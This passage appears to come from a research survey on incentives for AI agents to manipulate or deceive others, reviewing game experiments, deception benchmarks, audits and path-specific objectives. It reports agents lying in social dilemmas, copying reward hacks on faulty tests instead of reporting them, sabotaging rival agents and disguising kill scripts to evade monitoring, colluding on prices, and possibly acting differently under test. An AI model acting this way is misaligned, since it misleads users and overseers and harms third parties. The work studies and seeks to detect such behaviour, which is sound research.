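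In other cases, the answer again depends on the baseline. Press and Dyson's extortioner leaves a cooperating opponent with 1.91, more than it would get from mutual defection but less than from mutual cooperation. Similarly, the cooperators that met Advantage Alignment earned more than two greedy agents would have, but less than they earned with each other.

### How close are these games to deployed systems?

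Shaping works only on a target that keeps learning from the interaction. A language model with fixed weights cannot be shaped this way, although an opponent can still practise against it, as GPT-OSS-120B's losses show. Garcia Segura and colleagues worry more about models that keep training on data from their interactions with other agents. Foerster and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose makers might periodically retrain them on data from the whole fleet.

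The shaper also needs practice and information. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent they tested, so their results don't show that a shaper could exploit an opponent it hadn't trained against. LOLA normally requires access to the opponent's policy. When Foerster and colleagues made LOLA agents estimate that policy from behaviour in the Coin Game, the share of the agents' collected coins that matched their own colour fell from about 80% to 60%. M-FOS had access to the opponent's exact policy in the prisoner's dilemma, though not in the Coin Game. Advantage Alignment needs the other agents' advantages during training, which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

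Most of the games had two players, fixed payoffs and a small set of moves. Results on language models may also depend on the model. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B, all three training runs broke down and produced malformed text.

Repeated commercial dealings are probably a closer match, since the same systems can interact thousands of times and adjust to the results. Lu and colleagues suggest that future shapers could target trading models and recommendation systems. The target's owner may not easily notice a competitor shaping it, because each update would still look like an ordinary response to recent results.

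## Do language-model agents mislead others when it pays?

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found in *Deal or No Deal?* that agents that practised negotiating against a fixed imitation of human bargainers learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them, so that they could later give these up as a "compromise". Their reward was the value of the items they obtained, which makes it fairly clear why they bluffed. Most recent experiments instead use general-purpose language models that were not trained for the game. If one of these models misleads another agent, it may be responding to the payoffs, doing what its prompt suggests, or imitating bluffs in the human writing it learned from. In the last two cases, changing the payoffs might make no difference.

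### Private plans and public announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six standard games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then made public announcements one after another. Next, each agent chose an action, which did not have to match its announcement. After seeing the results, each agent rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and these ratings went into its next prompt.

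One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to whoever eats it and costs 8, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner scores 5 − 2 = 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, and 10 − 8 = 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more points of value and pays only a fifth of the extra 6. Switching raises that diner's score by 3.8 whatever the others order, and lowers everyone else's by 1.2. A diner does best by ordering the expensive dish and getting everyone else to order the cheap one.

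When all five agents were copies of the same model, they broke these shares of their announcements:

| Game | What tempts a player | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Ordering expensive and splitting the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catching more fish, though too large a total empties the lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
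| Volunteer's dilemma | Leaving someone else to volunteer | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Keeping tokens while others contribute theirs | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | Making no more effort than the least active player | 15% | 0% | 25% |

In about 79% of these cases, the agent's private plan already differed from what it later announced. That looks like deliberate deception, although Shi and colleagues caution that the plan is also text the model generates and may not reflect what causes its choice.

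Some of the results match what the payoffs would predict. GPT-5.2 and Claude were most honest in the weakest-link game, where everyone scores best if all choose the same high effort and nobody gains by misleading the others. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one in nearly every round. It gained nothing, because the other four players were copies of it that did the same, and all five scored 2.

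Llama's behavior is harder to explain. In the diner's dilemma, it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, giving up 3.8 points. In the bar game, it said it would go and then stayed home, so almost every agent scored 0. It is hard to see how either false announcement could have benefited Llama.

The prompt may also have encouraged false announcements. It told agents to maximise their outcome, stressed that the plan was private, and asked separately what they would do and what they would say. Every condition used this wording, so the experiment cannot show how often the models would make false announcements without it.

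Some groups became more honest over time without becoming more cooperative. In the public goods game, each agent has five tokens, and the group's total contribution is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among its members. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly every announcement in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. But judging by their payoffs, GPT-5.2 was openly contributing almost nothing by the end, while Claude was contributing about two tokens.

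### Which models lost to which?

Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. These are the average payoffs per round in the diner's dilemma when one agent sat with four copies of another model and made the first announcement:

| Single agent | Four others | Single agent's payoff | Others' payoff, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
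| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama's losses appeared in the first round and persisted over the next nine. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which supports this explanation. Its average fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

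Other results fit this explanation less well. Among its own copies, Llama ordered the cheap dish even after the others had announced the expensive one. It also kept losing to the GPT-5.2 agents, although it gave them trust ratings of only 1.2 in the early rounds and 1.8 in the later ones. Llama may order the cheap dish too often, in which case the other models gained more from that habit than from misleading it. The pattern reversed in one condition, where two Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the three GPT-5.2 agents sitting with them averaged 1.53.

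A gap in payoffs doesn't always mean that the lower scorer was harmed. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in the bar game as minimal, but their full results include a large one. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 7.40, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents were no worse off with Claude in the game, because they scored 0.01 when they played only with one another. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents averaged 2.99 among themselves but only 1.95 when they played with a Claude agent. Under Ward's definition, Claude could therefore have an incentive to manipulate in the diner's dilemma but not in the bar game.

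Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a more direct test of how easily a model is misled. Claude models made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The prompt never warned that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As that rate increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

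### Permission to lie

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) varied what the prompt said about lying but kept the payoffs the same. Twenty agents, all running the small OpenAI model GPT-5 mini, built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns and could attack neighbours to seize their industry. They all drew on a shared environment, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore it. In the main comparison, each agent told its neighbours every turn whom it would attack next, if anyone. Some prompts added that agents were allowed to lie.

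The share of declarations that did not match what the agent did next rose from 44% without that permission to 65% with it. Bhandary and colleagues sorted the mismatches into bluffs (announcing an attack and then holding back), diversions (attacking someone other than the announced target), and backstabs (promising peace and then attacking). Permission doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations and increased bluffs less. Backstabs stayed rare, at roughly 0.4% to 2%.

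The 44% probably overstates how often agents lied, because it includes every mismatch between what an agent announced and what it did, even if the agent announced an attack in good faith and called it off when the target built up its army. The rise of 21 percentage points is more informative, since the same scoring applied with and without permission. Permission did not make lying more profitable, so the rise looks like a response to the prompt.

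It is less clear whether lying helped the agents that lied, because Bhandary and colleagues report results only for whole populations. When populations were permitted to lie, the share of agents that survived rose from 26% to 40% if they had no record of their neighbours' honesty, and from 32% to 47% if they had one. The record made backstabs rarer but left the overall rate of false declarations about the same.

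### From games to deployed agents

These rates are shares of the opportunities the experimenters created. How often a deployed agent misleads others also depends on how often it makes promises it could gain by breaking, which neither study measured.

The choice of game can reverse the ranking of models. In the commons game, Llama was the most honest of the three, breaking 10% of its announcements while GPT-5.2 broke 74%. In the public goods game, Llama was the least honest, breaking 88% while GPT-5.2 broke 26%. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates for deployed systems. Comparing a tempting situation with a neutral one would at least show how much of the lying depends on the temptation.

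Deployed agents could be more or less honest than the models in these games. Bluffing is an accepted part of many games, so a model that bluffs about its dinner order might not lie to a supplier. Contracts, audits and customers who remember how it behaved may also discourage a company's agent from lying. But the agent may have private information to hide and tools that these players lacked. Its developers may also keep training it to get better results, which nobody did in these games.

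### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train models on results. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then learned to write more like the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for misleading claims.

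With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
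| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention its material. After training with text feedback, the model made up the claim that it was silicone.

The increases sound larger in relative terms. Qwen's rise on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, is a 189% increase. The paper's abstract also combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced the 6.3% sales increase raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

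False claims cannot account for most of the gains. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned an even contest into a unanimous win, Llama's share of choices would have risen by less than 0.2 points, but it rose by 5.9. Most of the improvement must have come from changes the check did not flag, perhaps in style. The misleading content looks more like a by-product of learning from winning messages than the main reason they won.

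Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The rise in misleading content was less consistent than these gains. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described only by demographics, such as age and income, instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again became more common on average, but the average change in election disinformation was zero, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

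As with the booking assistant rated by simulated users, the reward came from people's reactions and nobody asked for falsehoods, so the payoff is a more likely cause here than the prompt. Training on randomly chosen messages would show how much the content changes without a reward for winning.

El and Zou also tried to train a model through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention.

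### Cheating that spreads without persuasion

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another when nobody gains by spreading it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The rules prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated.

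Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The original cheater had no incentive to influence its teammates because its result did not depend on whether they copied it. Recommending the cheat also made little difference. In a version without labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 53 of 84 did when the cheater also recommended its approach in the team chat. A warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 18. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating after one, compared with 20% when the cheat had no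 label. An agent that did want to corrupt its team might therefore achieve more by getting a cheat marked as accepted than by arguing for it.

One of the two explanations Vaid considers is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When single agents were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without any example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this. Adding a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

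The other explanation is that agents learn a working method from the record. This would explain why many agents cheated even after seeing the cheat rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Both explanations are probably partly true, and neither requires one agent to mislead another.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

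### Sabotage and truces

Claude models behaved much worse when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. It based the set-up on something it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its script for killing rival programs as a system health monitor.

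Each agent here had a task, and the other agents were obstacles to completing it. This gave it a reason to mislead them, although its instructions did not tell it to and there was no table of payoffs. The setup is closer to the booking assistant's situation than to a game in which the prompt asks for a secret plan and a public announcement.

In the same conflict, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Greater capability did not reliably make agents more peaceful, and some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace. The truces may have been easier to reach because all three agents ran the same model. Anthropic expects agents to behave more variably in real-world use.

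A truce did not always end manipulation. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to decide which language to keep. In one, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". It won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had assigned them.

Agents that cooperate can also harm people outside the group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

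## How can an incentive to manipulate be detected?

A test for manipulation can look for an incentive in the set-up, for an agent's responsiveness to that incentive, or for manipulation that has already happened. For the booking assistant, these tests would check whether misleading users would raise its ratings, whether it would stop misleading them if that no longer raised its ratings, or whether its past conversations contain false claims. The tests can give different results, because an assistant can have the incentive without acting on it, or mislead users without having the incentive.

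### Checking a diagram by experiment

The path test can rule out an incentive using a causal diagram alone, but only if the diagram has the right variables and arrows. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check this by experiment. An agent would act differently if its actions had different effects, so an experimenter can change those effects and see whether the system adapts.

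In their simplest example, a mouse in the middle of three squares goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it heads right and 30% if it heads left. Suppose the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts heading left, it is responding to the location of the cheese. It should also switch direction if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. But if the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, changes to the ice should no longer affect which way it heads. That would show that the mouse's position matters to it only as a way to get cheese.

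To run the same experiment on a recommender, researchers would change how posts affect users' opinions, retrain the recommender and check whether it chose different posts. This would expose the problem with rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from past users' data. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a recommender's policy would change, even though its diagram shows no incentive to change opinions.

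An analyst can also miss an incentive by treating too little of the system as an agent. Many reinforcement learning systems combine a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, with an actor, which picks the action that the critic rates highest. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the system seems to have an incentive only to predict accurately. A diagram that treats the pair as one agent correctly shows an incentive to influence the world.

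These experiments have to cover the training process, because most policies don't change once trained. For example, a thermostat will keep switching on a heater that someone has rewired to cool the room, even though its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Retraining a large model under altered conditions is expensive. The experimenter must also be able to measure and change every variable, which is hard when one of them is a person's beliefs.

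The method can also overlook influence that works through expectations. Suppose Maria's assistant can affect only Omar's reward, while Omar's assistant can affect Maria's reward. Maria's assistant gains nothing from its own action, but it may gain if Omar's assistant expects it to retaliate. In a case with this structure, Kenton and colleagues found that their procedure failed to recognise the agent in the position of Maria's assistant as an agent.

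### A deception check based on behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote a program that checks whether a policy is deceptive by examining only what the agents do and would do. A signaller, S, deceives a target, T, about a claim if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the claim, and the claim is false.
- S does not believe the claim.

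As in the example of Bob's garage, the program tests for intention by checking whether S would accept a different policy if T's decision were guaranteed. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false.

In their war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its type and either defends or retreats. T sees only that choice and decides whether to attack. S gets 2 if T does not attack. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. T's policy is to attack only if S retreats.

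| S's policy | S's payoff if strong | S's payoff if weak | S's average | T's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (retreat if weak) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The program compares always defending with the honest policy. When a weak S defends, T holds back, as it would if it saw that S was strong. T would attack if it saw that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. If T were certain not to attack, S would average 3 by being honest and 2.9 by always defending, so S would switch to honesty. S therefore defends to prevent an attack. S also does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it observed. All the conditions for deception hold, so always defending is a deceptive policy.

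By the same reasoning, S does not believe that it is weak, even though it has observed that it is. The definition captures whether information changes what an agent does, not whether the agent has the information. The check also covers only the claim the analyst supplies, and would miss a threat that left T's beliefs accurate.

The program examines every possible situation, so it cannot miss a deceptive one. That is easy in the war game, which has two situations, but a setting described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling situations at random instead. But if a policy deceives in one situation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing the deception. The program also needs a model of how T would respond to things T never actually observes, and nobody has such a model of a real person.

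### Tempting language models

Researchers can test how a language model responds to incentives without retraining it, by changing the stakes described in its prompt. For *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks covering 28 professional scenarios, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. Both versions of a task had the same facts and tools, but one was neutral and the other added a temptation. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged whether the agent had misrepresented the situation, for instance by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that it did not exist.

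The table gives the share of deceptive runs in neutral and then tempting versions, for four of the nine models and for all nine on average:

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
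| Average of nine | 10% → 51% | 10% → 37% | 31% → 87% |

Temptation raised the deception rate by an average of 42 percentage points. Good behaviour in neutral tasks was a poor guide to behaviour under temptation, especially for Grok on long tasks. Coding tasks may have produced less deception because tests can expose false claims about code, whereas checking a medical or legal report can mean reconstructing many steps.

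Some of the temptations offered a reward, while others threatened a penalty, weakened the checks or added a conflicting demand. In tool-use tasks, rewards produced the most deception in eight of the nine models. This is better evidence of an incentive effect than the games with private plans provide, since every prompt in those games had the same wording. But the conflicting demands make the overall figures harder to interpret. In one scenario, the agent's department required it to preserve the original conclusion of a claim assessment without reopening the review. An agent that hid contrary evidence in that scenario may simply have been following this requirement.

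The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of the 100 cases they checked. Most of the disagreements arose because the judge was stricter about subtle concealment. A 3% error rate could explain all of GPT 5.6-Sol's 1.5% rate on neutral long tasks, but not its rise to 47.8%.

More temptation sometimes led to less deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with one temptation, a reward, then added the other three one by one. Deception fell from 58.7% with the reward alone to 19.3% with all four temptations, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that the combination made the deceptive purpose more obvious. If so, a test that combines too many temptations can make a model look safer than it is.

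### Auditing what a model wrote

A judge's single verdict on a whole reply may not show which facts the reply distorted. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one language model to split the background material into single facts and weight each from 1 to 3, where 3 means decisive. For each fact, another model gives the reply four scores from 0 to 1, for omission, falsehood, evasion and vagueness. *DECOR* averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average across the facts.

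Suppose the booking assistant knows that the user wants to visit New York (weight 1) and that the booking failed (weight 3). It replies only that the weather there is terrible, which is true. The failed booking might score 1 for omission, 1 for evasion and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.5. If the other fact scores 0, the total is

(1 × 0 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.375.

The audit can therefore detect a misleading reply that contains no false statement, but only if the auditor knows about the failed booking.

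Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 replies that people had labelled as deceptive or honest. With GPT-4o as the auditor, DECOR scored a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one 93.5% of the time. Asking GPT-4o directly whether each reply was deceptive achieved 89.9%. In 47 longer conversations, DECOR's figure fell to 65.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

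These figures measure how well the audit ranks replies, not how many honest replies it would wrongly flag. Almost half of the 600 replies were deceptive, but the share may be far lower in ordinary use. If one reply in 100 were deceptive, and an audit caught 90% of deceptive replies but wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones, about 11 of every 12 flags would be false.

Some of the human labels were uncertain. The two annotators agreed on 97% of replies about economic matters but only 78% of those about education, where it was hard to tell strategic vagueness from simplifying for a student. Many prompts also asked the model to deceive someone else on the user's behalf, such as by inventing an illness to excuse a celebrity's absences. Success on those replies is weaker evidence that the audit would catch a model misleading its own user.

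### Auditing prices for regret

A pricing algorithm leaves a record of prices and sales, though it makes no statements to check. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose using this record to estimate a seller's swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. This regret is low for a seller that best responds to the market. It is higher for a seller that keeps its price up so that its rivals will do the same, because that seller could have earned more in those rounds by undercutting them.

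In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit, and each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Both sellers earn more at 0.60 and 0.66. But if the first seller cut its price from 0.60 to 0.50 while the other stayed at 0.66, its profit per buyer would rise from about 0.171 to 0.177, and the audit has to detect that small difference.

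The record shows only how much sold at the posted price. If the algorithm chooses prices at random with known probabilities, the auditor can estimate how much would have sold at other prices. For a price that the algorithm posts 5% of the time, the auditor multiplies sales at that price by 20 and counts rounds at other prices as zero. The original method required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being posted in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by assuming that as much would have sold at an untried price as at the next lower price in use. Since raising a price never increases sales, this assumption can overstate a seller's regret but not understate it.

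They also show why ordinary regret is not enough. In one market, a seller can manipulate a mean-based rival into keeping prices high, so that both earn more than in equilibrium and neither has ordinary regret. At least one of them must then have swap regret, but that may be the manipulated seller. In the 200-round game in which an opponent exploited a learner's running totals, the learner's swap regret was 90 and the opponent's was 0, because the opponent could not have gained by swapping any of its moves. An audit of that record for swap regret would therefore flag the learner instead of the opponent that manipulated it.

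The audit can't establish intent either. Hartline's review points out that a seller who posts a high price to get rivals to raise theirs looks the same as one who posts it out of ignorance.

An algorithm can also pass if the regulator doesn't know its costs, because the audit uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. In simulations, sellers using Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would pass if the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

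The audit also requires a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, the algorithm posts each price it is using at least 5% of the time, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that the audit will pass sellers with regret below 0.01 and fail those above 0.02. By the formula in the 2025 paper, guaranteeing this takes about 7 billion rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues see the audit as best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

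### Hidden influence and hidden behaviour

A recommender could agitate its users by choosing which accurate posts to show them. Checking each post for distorted facts would not reveal this. Someone would have to compare how users changed with how they would have changed anyway, since news, friends and age also affect them. Velez and colleagues got this baseline in an eight-week chatbot study by randomly assigning some people to an ordinary chatbot. A company that gives everyone the same recommender has no comparison group. Even with one, a simple comparison of yes-or-no answers needs roughly 39,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point.

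Agents may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Hartline and colleagues give this as a reason to audit records from real markets instead of running pricing algorithms on simulated inputs. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests. A language model that can recognise artificial scenarios could similarly behave well only in those scenarios. Comparing the model's behaviour on neutral and tempting tasks does not solve this, because it might recognise both as tests and be honest in both. Records from real use are harder for an agent to fake, but they include only the temptations that arose. An auditor also cannot go back and remove the incentive to see whether the agent would have acted differently.

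## Can the incentive be removed from the training objective?

If a designer finds that an agent gains by manipulating someone, they can try to train it on an objective that doesn't count the gain. The agent then has the same opportunities to manipulate, but no reward for taking them. The shared value prior, by contrast, leaves the gain in place and is meant to outweigh it.

### Path-specific objectives

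In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. For example, a person's political beliefs are delicate because people disagree about which beliefs are best and may think it wrong for a company to rank them. A market price can be delicate because the law may forbid anyone to move it on purpose. An agent's own reward system is delicate because an agent that rewrote it could also delete the penalty for doing so.

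A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. Building one takes three steps:

1. Mark the delicate variables, Z.
2. Choose a default action, d, and estimate how Z would develop if the agent took it.
3. Score every possible action as though Z had developed that way, and let everything else respond to the action as usual.

The agent then chooses the action that maximises

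E[U with Z set to Z_d].

The value of Z in this formula does not depend on the agent's action, so no chain of arrows leads from that action through Z to the reward. By the path test, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z. A simple version of this approach rewards a recommender for clicks predicted from its users' original preferences, using the default that preferences stay as they were.

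In the paper's main example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or barge the person into the river:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, trip ends | Reward 1, trip ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, trip ends |
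| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and takes the short way, for a total score of 10. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, with the default that they stay where they are, the same plan scores 0 because the objective treats the person as still blocking the path. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

A penalty for barging would also work here. With a penalty of 11, barging would earn 10 − 11 = −1 and the long way would still earn 1. The path-specific objective produces the same behaviour without anyone having to choose a penalty, which matters when the delicate state is a set of beliefs.

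The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. If the person falls into the river by accident, the default changes to "in the river" and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by mistake and then used the clear path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as useful, but the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid such accidents or to help the person out of the water.

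### A recommender that should leave tastes alone

They also tried the method on a simulated recommender built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Twenty recommenders learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps, copies of the best performers replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

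Farquhar and colleagues marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a good service may fairly try to win loyal users. They then changed the score used to select recommenders, replacing each user's actual preferences with one of three defaults:

- the preferences the user started with
- the preferences the user would have developed if shown random articles
- the preferences given by a simple rule, in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step

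All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, the second slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

The new objective removed the reward for changing users' preferences, but those preferences kept drifting. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them, because seeing a topic made users like it more. An accurate recommender changed them faster as a side effect of predicting well, since it kept showing each user the same topics.

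### What has to be true for this to work

The method is safe only if side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call such a state stable and compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already hold them despite pressure from many directions. Proving that a state is stable seems hard, though a single bad outcome can show that it isn't.

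The earlier recommender with calm and outraged posts shows what depends on this. If its user's mood is delicate and the default is that the user stays calm, the scores are:

| | Calm posts | Outraged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, ordinary score | 5 | 8 |
| Version A, path-specific score | 5 | 5 |
| Version B, ordinary score | 5 | 8 |
| Version B, path-specific score | 5 | 8 |

In version A, outraged posts earned extra clicks only by agitating the user, so they lose their advantage once the incentive is removed. In version B, the posts are catchy in themselves, so the recommender still chooses them and the user ends up just as agitated as before. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar worry about content that most interests someone with a given worldview and also happens to radicalise them.

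The designers also need a causal model, and experiments alone usually can't supply it. To measure a path-specific effect over several steps, they would have to observe a user who saw one series of posts but whose beliefs developed as if they had seen another. They can calculate the effect in a simulator or estimate it with further assumptions. A poor estimate doesn't restore the incentive, provided that the substituted values don't depend on the agent's action, but it makes the agent optimise for a person who doesn't exist. When the delicate state is the user's beliefs, the designers also need a way to measure it.

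Choosing the default raises the same difficulty as choosing a baseline for harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is also an ethical decision.

### Blocking influence or blocking deception

When the target is another agent, the designer can treat the target's decision as the delicate part. Sahbane and colleagues did this in two small games and compared it with shielding, which lets the agent influence the target but rejects policies that fail a deception check.

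Their shield starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever training produces a better policy, the program from their war game checks whether it deceives the target, using the current safe policy for comparison. The new policy becomes the safe policy if it passes, and otherwise the agent keeps the old one.

In the war game, a weak signaller gained by defending as if it were strong. The path-specific objective leaves out the effect of the signaller's move on the other player's attack. The signaller is then trained only on the direct payoff for its own move, so it learns to be honest. Shielding led to the same policy.

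In the second game, the signaller sees a number, X, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. It sends a number to the target, which then bets on X. The signaller normally gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0, if X is 2). An unrestricted signaller lies in those cases and tells the truth in the rest. The target still does best to believe it, because its bets are then right 90% of the time, compared with 33% if it guessed.

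| Training | War game | Number game |
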